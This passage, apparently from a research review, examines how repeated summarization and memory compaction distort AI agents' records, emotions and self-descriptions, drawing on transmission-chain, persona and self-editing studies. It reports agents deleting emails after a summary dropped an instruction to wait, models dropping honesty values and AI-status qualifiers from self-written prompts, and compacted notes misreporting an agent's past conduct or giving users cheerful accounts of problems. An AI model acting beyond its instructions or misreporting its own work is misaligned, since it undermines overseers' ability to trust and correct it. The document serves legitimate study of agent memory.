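The notes as a whole become more emotional, even though no individual sentence does. A researcher would find amplification when scoring the whole text but muting when scoring only the grievance.

If nine ordinary remarks arrive before each later pass, the grievance's share eventually falls back to about 10%. But if each batch also brings a new grievance, after ten passes the notes would hold ten grievances and about nine ordinary remarks, even though only one in ten of the incoming remarks was a grievance.

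### Five experiments repeated with ChatGPT

The main evidence for amplification comes from Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five experiments in which people had passed texts along a chain. They asked the model to shorten the text and said it could omit information. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three steps, and ran five chains per experiment. The last column below gives the estimated difference in retention, in percentage points.

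| Content that survived better | Compared with | Examples | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | A wife cooks for a dinner party; she goes out for drinks first | 6 |
| Negative | Positive | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold; she gets moved to business class | 12 |
| Social | Nonsocial | A student has an affair with a professor; she wakes up late | 32 |
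| Threat-related | Other negative or neutral | A shoe strap can cause sprained ankles; the fabric may smell | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Other content in two creation myths | Hairs from a man's chin become spiders | 8 |

ChatGPT favored the same kinds of content as people had in all five experiments, but the two largest differences may have arisen because the favored content mattered more to the texts. The running-shoe text was a consumer report for a friend who was considering buying the shoes, so a good summary should keep a warning about injuries. When Acerbi and Stubbersfield left the threats out, negative statements had only a 7-point advantage over neutral ones. The advantage of social content came largely from gossip, but an affair with a professor is a bigger part of a story than the weather, so a summarizer that kept the main events would have kept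 it too.

The story about the airline passenger also included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively. This makes the summary more negative than its source, which goes beyond keeping some details and dropping others. An agent that did the same might turn "the customer asked about the refund again" into "the customer complained about the refund".

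Most of the change happened at the first step, so these experiments are better evidence about a single summary than about repeated ones. Four of the five also used only one text each, and repeating a chain with the same text doesn't show whether the result holds for other texts. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the biases come from the training data, because people prefer to pass on such content and so write more of it. They therefore expected later models to share the biases. Later studies with newer models have used different texts and mostly measured tone.

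### Emotional posts after 100 steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested emotion in the same kind of 100-step chains they used for facts and certainty. They wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job after five years, starting a new one and moving to another city. The versions ranged from a flat announcement to one in which the writer is "SHAKING" and crying. A language model rated each text's emotional intensity and valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral valence.

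| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps | Valence at the start | Valence after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely factual | 2.30 | 1.06 | 5.12 | 4.16 |
| Mildly emotional | 3.16 | 1.83 | 5.51 | 4.91 |
| Moderately emotional | 4.02 | 3.17 | 5.52 | 4.84 |
| Strongly emotional | 5.05 | 1.50 | 5.89 | 3.01 |
| Extremely emotional | 6.75 | 3.65 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

Intensity fell at every level, and the two strongest posts lost by far the most. Ghafouri and Ferrara compare this to a thermostat that pulls text toward a muted baseline. The figures are good evidence of muting but weak evidence that the posts converge on such a baseline, because the final scores still cover 58% of the original range. Unlike the texts about sweeteners, the posts also all moved in the same direction, and even the flat one became less emotional. A model that only dropped some emotional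 words at each step could produce the same pattern.

The strongly emotional post, whose writer was both "thrilled" and "terrified", ended up slightly negative. According to Ghafouri and Ferrara, the model may have removed the happy context and left words that suggest distress. But the intensity was only 1.50, so there can't have been much distress left. Each level had just one post, so this result may depend on that post's exact wording.

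In their other test, which is more like an agent's history, the researchers combined all five posts into one text as reactions from different people. The intensity of the most intense content fell from 6.85 to 2.51, while that of the least intense fell only from 2.31 to 1.22. Strong feelings therefore weakened even when the same text also contained mild ones. The researchers didn't track whose news survived, so the excited writers may still have taken up a growing share of the text.

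### Which emotions remain recognizable

In another set of chains, the career change stayed the same but the emotion varied. A model judged which of five emotions best described each text after 100 steps, and again after one more rewrite in which Gemini had to share the text with a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still recognizable after 100 steps | Still recognizable after the rewrite for a human |
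|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most angry posts remained angry through 100 steps, but they became more positive and more hopeful. Their valence rose from 1.28 to 2.24, and their hope rose by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, so it could label even a faintly angry text as angry.

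The figure for hope exaggerates the loss, since the other 68% of hopeful posts became joyful. Disgust did disappear, with about 61% of the disgusted posts coming out hopeful and 33% anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive better than complex ones, but psychologists usually count disgust as basic. A simpler explanation may be that the disgusted post contained moral condemnation and language about contamination, which a model trained to be polite might not repeat. With only one post per emotion, the study can't separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the wording.

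The rewrite for a human reader changed the anxious posts far more than the previous 100 steps had, and more than half of the posts became hopeful. An agent might therefore keep an accurate note about a worrying problem and still give its user a cheerful report. A researcher who judges an agent's memory by what the agent tells users could also underestimate how much negative material the memory contains.

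### When arguments compete for space

Whether an item survives also depends on what else is in the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with arguments about two policies, allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods and letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each text had two strong arguments and two weak ones, based on earlier research into what people find persuasive. The strong arguments about apartments concerned housing costs and neighborhood character, and the weak ones concerned emissions and local control. They listed eight key ideas for each argument and counted how many remained after 100 steps.

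When all four arguments shared a text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the weak ones 14%. When each argument was summarized in its own chain, the strong ones had only a 4-point advantage on housing and did slightly worse than the weak ones on the speaker. The argument about emissions kept 34% of its ideas when summarized alone but 14% when summarized with the others. Sharing a text also lowered the share kept from an argument about the university's reputation from 38% to 15%, but raised it for the free-speech argument from 18% to 27%. Arguments for and against the policies were preserved about equally well.

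Averaged over all eight arguments, the weak ones lost 15 points under competition and the strong ones lost 3, but with so few arguments that difference could be due to chance. "Strong" also meant persuasive here, not emotional. Even so, the results show why a striking event should be tested in a history that also contains routine material. A chain containing only the event would not reveal any advantage it has over that material.

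A threat can also seem more important to readers of the final text even if it survives little better than other content. After 100 steps, the argument about physical safety at the speaker's event had kept 29% of its ideas, compared with 27% for the free speech argument. But people who read a text from the end of the chain rated the importance of safety at 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.00 among those who read the original. The two groups rated free speech about the same.

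### Insults disappear, but negative content often stays

A summary can remove rude language and still report bad news. In their 50-step chains, Perez and colleagues used one program to estimate toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and another to score how positive the wording was. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, but when models rephrased a text, the spread of positivity scores stayed close to that of the original texts.

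Texts became more positive on average when models continued them or took inspiration from them than when models rephrased them. The positivity score that texts drifted toward, called the attractor, was lower for the smaller Llama 3 model than for the two GPT and two Mistral models. With both Llama 3 models, the texts split into two clusters of positivity scores, so a single attractor describes them poorly.

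Measuring toxicity after only one step can be misleading. When models wrote text inspired by an earlier text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after the first step, but Llama 3's was much less toxic after nine steps. A developer who chose a model for compaction by checking one summary could therefore pick the wrong one for a long task.

If the results for rephrasing carry over to compaction by current models, a user's furious complaint should lose its insults quickly but remain a complaint. The figures don't show whether the complaint would take up more of the summary.

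### Why news summaries lose anger more easily than fear

The largest recent study tests single summaries by current products. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of political news from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. Overall, the summaries were less emotional than the articles, but the effect depended on the emotion:

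| Emotion | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Summaries of articles on immigration, crime and the Middle East introduced fear at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it, although the differences could be due to chance. A language model scored the emotions and agreed with human readers 80% of the time on anger and 74% on fear, so the fear figures are less reliable.

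To find out where the fear came from, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did. It came from how the summaries selected and arranged facts, not from invented facts. Usually the summary stated a threat, conflict or criticism briefly and directly, and weakened the hedges or left out the context. In one unusual case, an article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out.

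This largely reconciles the two sides. A summary replaces the original wording, so it often loses the anger expressed there. A threat often survives because it is part of the content, and it stands out more once the reassuring context is gone. The same could happen in an agent's memory. If a database migration nearly failed but a backup protected the data, a short summary might keep the near failure and drop the backup, making the note more alarming than the event despite its calm tone.

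Summaries can also mute praise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared Amazon reviews with summaries by older models and found that the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral. This change occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5, and in 21% of those by a small Microsoft model. The study doesn't show whether the summaries dropped the praise or only toned it down.

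### Is muting a product of training?

Preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly, may be one cause of muting. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emotional tone of two small models' summaries varied 30–40% less after such training. The paper attributes this mainly to a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

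That explanation is hard to accept. The earlier version wrote the more emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more emotion, but in their results it went with more neutral summaries. Perez and colleagues also compared two models with and without this later stage of training. They found no clear change in where positivity or toxicity settled, although training seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. Preference training may still contribute to muting, but neither study establishes how.

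Models can also make text more emotional when they rewrite it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models revised people's essays, positive words became 37–54% more frequent and negative words 24–38% more frequent. The models were editing the essays rather than condensing them. An agent whose harness prompts it to "improve" its notes could therefore make them more emotional, while one that has to shorten them might do the opposite.

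### Importance scores in agent memory

Some memory systems don't leave the choice entirely to a summarizer. They give each memory a score, which can favor striking events before anyone rewrites a word. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of characters run by a language model, the model rated how important each memory was when it stored it. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. To decide what a character would remember, the system then calculated

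score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the α values are weights.

For example, the billing agent might have two equally recent memories, with all the weights set to 1. One describes an outage, with an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.3 to the current task. The other describes an invoice format, with an importance of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.8. Importance and relevance add up to 1.2 for the outage and 1.0 for the invoice format, so the outage ranks first even though the invoice format is more relevant.

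If a harness also consolidates the memories it retrieves most often, the outage has more chances to enter the agent's general notes. The outage could then take up a larger share of memory even if each rewrite described it more calmly. A score assigned when the outage happened would also stay high unless the harness updated it.

Importance differs from emotion, since a model could rate a dull security rule highly, but some designs deliberately favor emotional content. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) describes memory systems that rank events by emotional salience and let the highest-ranked ones fade slowly. *PsychoAgent* (2026) adds a measure of emotional salience to retrieval, on the grounds that similarity in meaning can't identify events with unresolved emotional significance.

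No published experiment seems to have measured whether importance scores make striking events dominate an agent's memory across repeated passes. The closest is a single-pass test by Chen and Cheng (2026) in *Learning What to Remember*. They kept 30% of the messages in each of 479 long chat histories, using a selection method that could not see the question to be asked later, and measured how much of the evidence needed to answer it remained. Choosing messages at random would keep about 30% of the evidence, but choosing the most emotional ones kept only 20%.

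Emotion was more useful when combined with other signals. A method that also considered who made a statement, how closely it related to the user and how well it fitted the session's topic kept 77% of the evidence, and it gave emotional intensity one of the largest weights. That weight may exaggerate emotion's influence, because a measure that is near zero for most messages needs a large weight to have any effect. Chen and Cheng also scored emotion with a simple program that looks at words and structure, and a language model's importance ratings might select quite different messages.

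Selecting by emotion can also attach a feeling to the wrong event. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, asked a memory system about 1,103 stored experiences. When it searched by emotion alone, it recovered the right emotion for 29% of the questions but the right event for only 4%. When it searched by facts, it found the right event 72% of the time, though in another 10% of cases it returned the right emotion with the wrong event. An agent with this problem might recall that a migration had gone badly but misremember which migration it was.

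Researchers could test importance scores directly by giving an agent forty routine edits and one dramatic failure, then having it consolidate its memory many times with and without the scores. They would need to record whether the failure survived, how much of the memory it took up and how strongly the notes described it, because any of these could change without the others.

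## How repeated rewriting could change an agent's description of itself

An agent's memory can also contain statements about the agent, such as a note that it handled a job badly. No published experiment seems to have passed such statements through repeated compaction and compared the results with what the agent did. The rewriting chains described so far used news stories, puzzle strategies, users' instructions and posts by invented people. Predictions about self-descriptions therefore have to rest on how those texts changed, and on two experiments in which models deliberately edited descriptions of themselves.

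Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could take an agent with a complete log of its work, give it several notes about its own conduct, some accurate and some not, and compact the notes many times among other material. For comparison, they would also need the same notes written about a different agent, because nobody knows whether models treat first-person text differently. They might, since developers train models to describe themselves in certain ways but have no reason to do the same for a subject such as a library renovation.

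### From one migration to a character flaw

In an invented example, a billing agent moves a database in March, and Ana, an engineer at the company, thinks the agent hurried. The agent writes a note, and later rewrites shorten it.

| Pass | The note | What the pass removed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I probably rushed the March migration; Ana thought so, but the logs were incomplete." | |
| 1 | "I rushed the March migration, as Ana said." | A lost hedge: "probably" and the incomplete logs |
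| 2 | "I rushed the migration." | A lost source: the judgment was Ana's |
| 3 | "I tend to rush." | An episode turned into a trait |

Each edit looks small next to the version before it, but the last note makes a claim that the first one did not.

Some made-up numbers show how far the claim has outrun the evidence. Suppose one agent in five is hasty, hasty agents rush half their jobs, and careful agents rush a tenth of theirs. If this agent certainly rushed the March migration, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is hasty at

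(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

If there is only a 60% chance that the agent rushed in March, which is closer to the original note, the chance that it tends to rush is 38%. If the raw record also shows nine other jobs that it did without hurrying, that chance falls below 1%, even if it definitely rushed in March. "I tend to rush" leaves out both the doubt about March and the nine unhurried jobs.

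### How likely each step is

Language models tend to drop hedges when they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In one radiology report, lung disease was a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a small model paraphrased it as the cause.

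Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The later passes had less effect than the first, since the total would have reached 67% if each pass had affected a fifth of the sentences still unchanged. A language model judged the certainty. People agree only weakly with one another on such judgments, but the model came closer to their average than a typical person did. The rewriting models also didn't have to save much space, whereas a compactor does and can easily cut words like "probably" to do so.

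In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, hedged texts also became more certain, but emphatic ones became less certain. If an agent's descriptions of itself follow that pattern, "I probably rushed" should become more certain, while "I ruin every migration" might become less so.

Memory systems can also lose the source of a claim. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for agents. Both turned a tentative remark into a flat assertion in all ten constructed cases, while a store that kept the conversation word for word never did. In one case, mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". Both products used the same model to extract facts, so the result may be partly due to that model.

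*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier count by Kwon, in which 55% of memories drawn from conversational hearsay lost the wording that showed how well supported they were, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. An agent's doubts about its own work probably read more like conversation than business email. The paper attributes the loss to developers tuning memory systems for size, speed and retrieval, all of which improve when words that aren't needed to answer a question are cut. If someone later asks how the migration went, "I rushed it" answers the question without Ana's name, so the name could be cut.

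Less evidence supports the step from episode to trait. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories of an agent that does simulated household chores. The record of an episode involving a remote control first included where the agent had put it, then shrank to one entry in a list of finished tasks, and then disappeared. A general lesson about a desk lamp survived, but eventually lost the list of objects that had confirmed it. If notes about the agent behave the same way, "I tend to rush" should outlast the record of the March migration. But these are two selected cases, and the lamp lesson had several confirmations, not just one. Lessons in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' puzzle notes also lost the conditions under which they applied.

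At least one research team seems to have expected summaries of people to turn specific memories into general preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to keep a running summary of a user with details such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" instead of "likes fondue". The prompt doesn't show how often a model would generalize this way without that instruction.

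New episodes can also correct a harsh self-description. The household agent in *Use and Disuse* had failed to find an apple and a potato before running out of actions. After it found the same kinds of object in later episodes, its memory was revised to attribute the earlier failures to the number of actions that searching takes. Three migrations done without rushing might similarly correct the billing agent's description of itself. But a compactor given "I tend to rush" alongside the log of the next job may also interpret an ambiguous delay or shortcut as another sign of rushing, and the trait would then seem to have a second piece of evidence.

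The agent may also mistake a verdict in the summary for one it reached itself, as some agents did in Woolford and Suzuki's coding session. Most of those agents knew they were working from a second-hand account, and one made the mistake even while quoting the summary as the verdict's source. They could have checked the verdict by reading the code, but an agent can't check a self-description such as "I tend to rush" without a log of how it has worked.

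### The note that fades away

Repeated rewriting could also turn the same note into a favorable self-description. In a second invented sequence, the first pass produces "The March migration raised questions that the logs could not settle", which leaves out who may have been at fault. The second produces "I reviewed the March migration and learned from the feedback", which replaces the doubt with a lesson. The third produces "I work carefully and welcome feedback", which contains nothing specific to this agent and would lead a reader to conclude nearly the opposite of "I tend to rush".

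Similar changes occurred in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, where disagreements between people became lists of considerations and strong feelings became mild ones. But negative content often survives after its emotional wording is gone, which would favor the harsher note. The prompt probably matters too. A model prompted to consolidate memories into general lessons is likely to write down a trait, while one prompted to record the state of the task during compaction is unlikely to mention March at all.

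Omitting every note about an agent may be the most direct way to make its self-description generic, because the agent then has to answer from its training when someone asks it to describe itself. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5. The harness put Paul's persona in the system prompt only when a session began, so on later turns the model received the conversation history without it. After a few automated checks, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else.

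Fraile Navarro recreated the fault and looked at 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", 17 of the 18 identified primarily as Claude. All 17 agents in a comparison group, which received the persona on every turn, answered as Paul. This is only indirect evidence about compaction, because the cause was a missing prompt and the history was never compressed. It does show that a model has a default identity to fall back on, even when the history contains another one.

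In one follow-up test, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else when a conversation with a person, rich in details of the persona, came just before the prompt disappeared. When a single automated check came before it instead, eight out of ten did. Compaction shortens this kind of conversation, so it could remove context the agent needs to maintain the persona. However, *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured how agents' personas drift in long coding sessions, found that compaction neither reset the drift nor made it worse.

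Agents might also grow more alike. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models described how people's personalities would change after major life events. The changes leaned in particular directions, and differences between individuals shrank. The paper's proposed system revises a lasting trait only when events provide enough evidence and the revision states which situations it covers. Under that rule, one doubtful migration shouldn't be enough for an agent to add "I tend to rush" to its description of itself.

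### Desert agents that revise their profiles

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because its agents revise written descriptions of themselves in response to events. The 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a simulated desert with too little water. Their characters range from a teacher looking for lost pupils to a poisoner for hire. Each agent has an original profile that never changes and a current profile that it can revise. Both list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Each agent also scores its memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the total score of its new memories reaches a threshold, the agent sees both profiles and its most important memories, then decides whether to revise its current profile.

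Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The most common theme was self-deception, with 27 (24%). One agent wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power", which sounds more like an outsider's criticism of Drusa than something Drusa would say. That might reflect the model's own moral vocabulary. But the researchers ran no agents without personas, so they can't separate the model's habits from the effect of the characters and the desert setting.

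The case most like the invented note is Hale, a water trader whose original profile calls it "constitutionally allergic to charity". In one run, Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade. It first recorded that it had failed its own boundaries "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice", but its final personality description included "capable of self-deception", which turned an account of its conduct into a trait. The trait may be fair, since Hale was describing a repeated pattern and not a single event. However, Ng and colleagues did not test whether such revisions match what agents had done or predict what they do next. In six of the nine runs, Hale died before its first reflection.

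Such deaths distort the whole sample. In the runs with the first random seed, only three of 75 agents survived, all at the lowest level of water loss. Nine agents changed their boundaries at that level, compared with four at each of the two higher levels, perhaps only because the others died before they could make a change. The experiment used only three seeds for each level. The prompt may also encourage change by showing an original self beside a current one, although it includes a statement that most reflections change nothing.

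A separate study varied the threshold, with one 40-step run at each setting:

| Importance needed before reflecting | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

A lower threshold led to more and earlier revisions, which was almost inevitable because it gave agents more chances to reflect. Each of these eight agents revised its profile only once, so this part of the work includes no repeated rewriting.

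Counting changes was also misleading. With the first seed and the mildest water loss, the seven ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, which looks like a drift toward kindness. The gain fell to one when the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protect others.

### Models that rewrite their own system prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) includes many more rewrites. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each began with an empty system prompt and tools for writing a new one. At every step, the model drafted a prompt, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Each model completed nine runs: three with no goal, three to make itself happier and three to make itself better. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 versions.

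Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, after one to ten versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov let another run continue, it was still going at version 101. When GPT-4o's task was to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were new, while the length barely changed. Much of this was relabeling, as when "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic". GPT-4o then compared answers written under successive prompts without knowing which was which, and it showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. The wording of a self-description can therefore keep changing without making any difference that the model can detect.

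In one of the runs where Gemini 3 Pro tried to become happier, it named itself the Weaver, the Gardener, the Resonator and the Prism. It criticized each identity in turn and returned to earlier ones every four or five versions.

The models' stated values changed less than their wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs, usually from the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty.

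Factual statements about the model could also disappear. In one of GPT-4o's happiness runs, an early prompt included "As an AI, I don't experience emotions in the human sense". By version 10, the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI, and near the end it included "I find deep joy". The instruction to become happier encouraged this change, and nothing in the process protected the earlier qualification.

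Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without self-editing, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. This supports the idea that a model has a default way of describing itself. But every run started from the same empty prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model starting with a different description would drift toward its default.

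### Editing on purpose and compressing in passing

A model that edits its own prompt is working directly on its description of itself. It can read the whole text, consider each line and leave everything as it is. In the text a compactor summarizes, a remark about the agent may be one sentence among thousands about something else. The compactor also runs whenever the context fills up, so the Claude models' willingness to stop editing would not protect a note from the next pass.

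The two experiments also removed the main ways in which compression does damage. The desert agents saw their original profile on every turn, and their system prompt described change as "never something that happens to you by being forgotten". Stroganov's models had no past conduct to describe, so their prompts could not misreport it. A model that lost an aim such as "Be honest" would probably write it again, but a lost claim about one event, such as "I probably rushed the March migration", can be restored only from the record.

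One run resembled compression. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trying to make itself happier, wrote a 269-word prompt, expanded it to 371 words, and then cut it to 188, 73, 50 and finally eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It removed permissions, instructions and qualifiers because it considered them overhead. The final version also omits embracing uncertainty, which the first had listed as a core value. Sonnet tested the 50-word and eight-word versions and found no loss of ability, but its tests could not show whether facts about its past would be lost, because the prompt never contained any.

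## Does a changed memory change how the agent acts and who it says it is?

A distorted self-description can mislead anyone who reads it, but it changes what an agent does only if the agent acts on it. Compaction can clearly change behavior, as when agents deleted emails after a summary had dropped the instruction to wait. The effect of a note such as "I tend to rush" is harder to predict because it doesn't specify an action. The agent might rush to match the note, take extra care to compensate, or ignore it. Ng and colleagues' desert agents rewrote their own profiles, but nobody checked whether their behavior changed accordingly.

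Different studies have measured an agent's manner, the name it answers to, and its behavior after someone changed its description or memory.

### Long sessions change an agent's manner, with or without compaction

*ContextEcho* measured how far coding agents move away from the usual manner of an AI assistant during long jobs. Twenty-nine people donated 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex. The researchers copied each session at many points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer like "I don't have personal preferences" earned a 3, while one that picked Python earned a 0. The researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. Drift is the score after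 filler minus the score after the real session.

In a comparison of 23 models on one long session, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Drift often appeared almost at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted by 0.68 points after a single step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the same amount after 25, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in the first 1,500 steps. Claude wrote the session's replies, so some of the drift in other companies' models may have come from picking up Claude's style. Newer models vary just as much. In September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by 0.01.

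If drift came from accumulated history, compaction should reduce it. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.02). The whole interval is within 0.08 points of zero, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

That margin is wide for the model they tested. Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.165 points on average, so a change of 0.07 would be almost half of its drift, and some of the other judge models found no drift in it. The timing of the measurements may also have hidden an effect. In the session used to compare models, the researchers took their first measurement about 100 steps after each compaction. Some models drift within 25 steps, so compaction could have reset their manner and they could have drifted again before that measurement.

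The score also measures little of what an agent's memory contains. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" drifted by only 0.09 points in six models that drifted overall, compared with 0.61 for questions about coding and the model itself. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the agent's own history. False statements about an agent's past could therefore build up in its memory without changing this score.

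An agent's manner also doesn't reliably predict how it acts. In one test, researchers told models to output a single command with no introduction. Claude Opus 4.1 obeyed 17.5 percentage points less often after real session text than after filler, even though its manner had hardly changed. When models continued the same task, the real text helped them use tools correctly, probably because it contained information about the task.

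### A reminder that restores the manner

One short exchange brought nearly all the models back to the usual manner. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then gives an example of a bare one-line command. To find out whether the content mattered, the researchers compared it with placebos that had the same structure but dealt with something else. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5:

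| Text inserted before the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Identity reminder with the example command | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unit conversions alone produced a third of the reminder's improvement (0.46 of 1.37 points), so almost any terse, orderly exchange helps. The rest comes from the reminder's content, which nearly supplies the highest-scoring answer. A model that has just read that it has no preferences is likely to repeat this when someone asks for its favorite language. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, so it seems to impose a manner of answering rather than restore one the model had lost.

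The reminder's effect was still strong about 100 messages later, when the effect of restating the session's original goal had largely worn off. But the reminder did no better than a placebo of unit conversions on output formats it never mentioned. Claude Sonnet 5 followed these formats 82% of the time without any insertion, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the unit conversions.

### The agent that stopped answering as Paul

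Fraile Navarro's work on the personal assistant Paul concerns which name the agent answers to, a simpler matter than its manner. In the original incident in February 2026, the agent even denied that it could send messages on Discord, the chat service where its user had just greeted it.

The agent failed because the harness didn't resend its persona. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks gradually pushed out the persona. But as long as the persona stayed in the system prompt, the agent never failed in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the incident.

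In the main experiment, sessions included 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated checks before the user's message arrived. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it appeared only on the first turn. In 31 of those failures, the agent treated Paul as someone else. In others, it denied having access to Discord or sent the user the standard reply to an automated check.

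The failures did not become more common with repetition. All ten sessions failed after one check, all ten after three, seven of ten after seven, and all ten after 15. If each check weakened the persona a little, as the accumulation view suggests, far fewer sessions should have failed after one check than after 15. Only the form of the failure changed. After one check, half of the agents sent only the standard reply, but after 15 none did, and more of them explained that the message was for Paul.

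Fraile Navarro put the persona back in the system prompt in ten sessions, and this fixed all ten. Contradicting the agent, as the user had done in the original incident, got only 13 of 37 agents to chat normally again.

### An identity in the text and an identity in use

Fraile Navarro distinguishes between represented and enacted identity. An identity is represented if the agent's context contains information about it, and enacted if the agent speaks as that identity when it says "I". In the failed sessions, the history still contained information about Paul, but the agent spoke as Claude.

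Ordinary conversation can hide this. In one follow-up, the persona was missing and the user's greeting didn't mention Paul by name. None of the ten agents seemed confused, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked who they were.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an agent may be able to recall its name, values and commitments separately, even though they do not all influence it at the moment it acts. Testing recall one item at a time would then make the agent's identity look more stable than it is. Inspecting a compacted memory has the same limitation, because finding an accurate self-description there does not establish that the agent will act on it.

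The Paul experiments covered one model in one harness and ran the automated checks in quick succession instead of over hours or days. They also don't show whether the agent did its work differently while calling itself Claude. That name was accurate, since Claude is the underlying model. Another user reported the same fault three months later, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it by sending the persona on every turn.

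### Restoring the description but not the memories

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether an agent returns to its old behavior when someone restores its original self-description but leaves its memories alone. The original description told the agent to be careful, thorough and aware of uncertainty. An edited version told it to be concise, decisive and quick to act. While the edited version was in use, the agent received repeated requests for speed and decided which of them to store.

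GPT-4.1-mini then answered five ambiguous workplace questions, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause before the end of the quarter. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memories | Edited traits | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
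| Edited | Requests for speed | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Requests for speed | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the score for the edited traits from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description, the score was still 3.4 points above where it had started, so the share of the change that remained was

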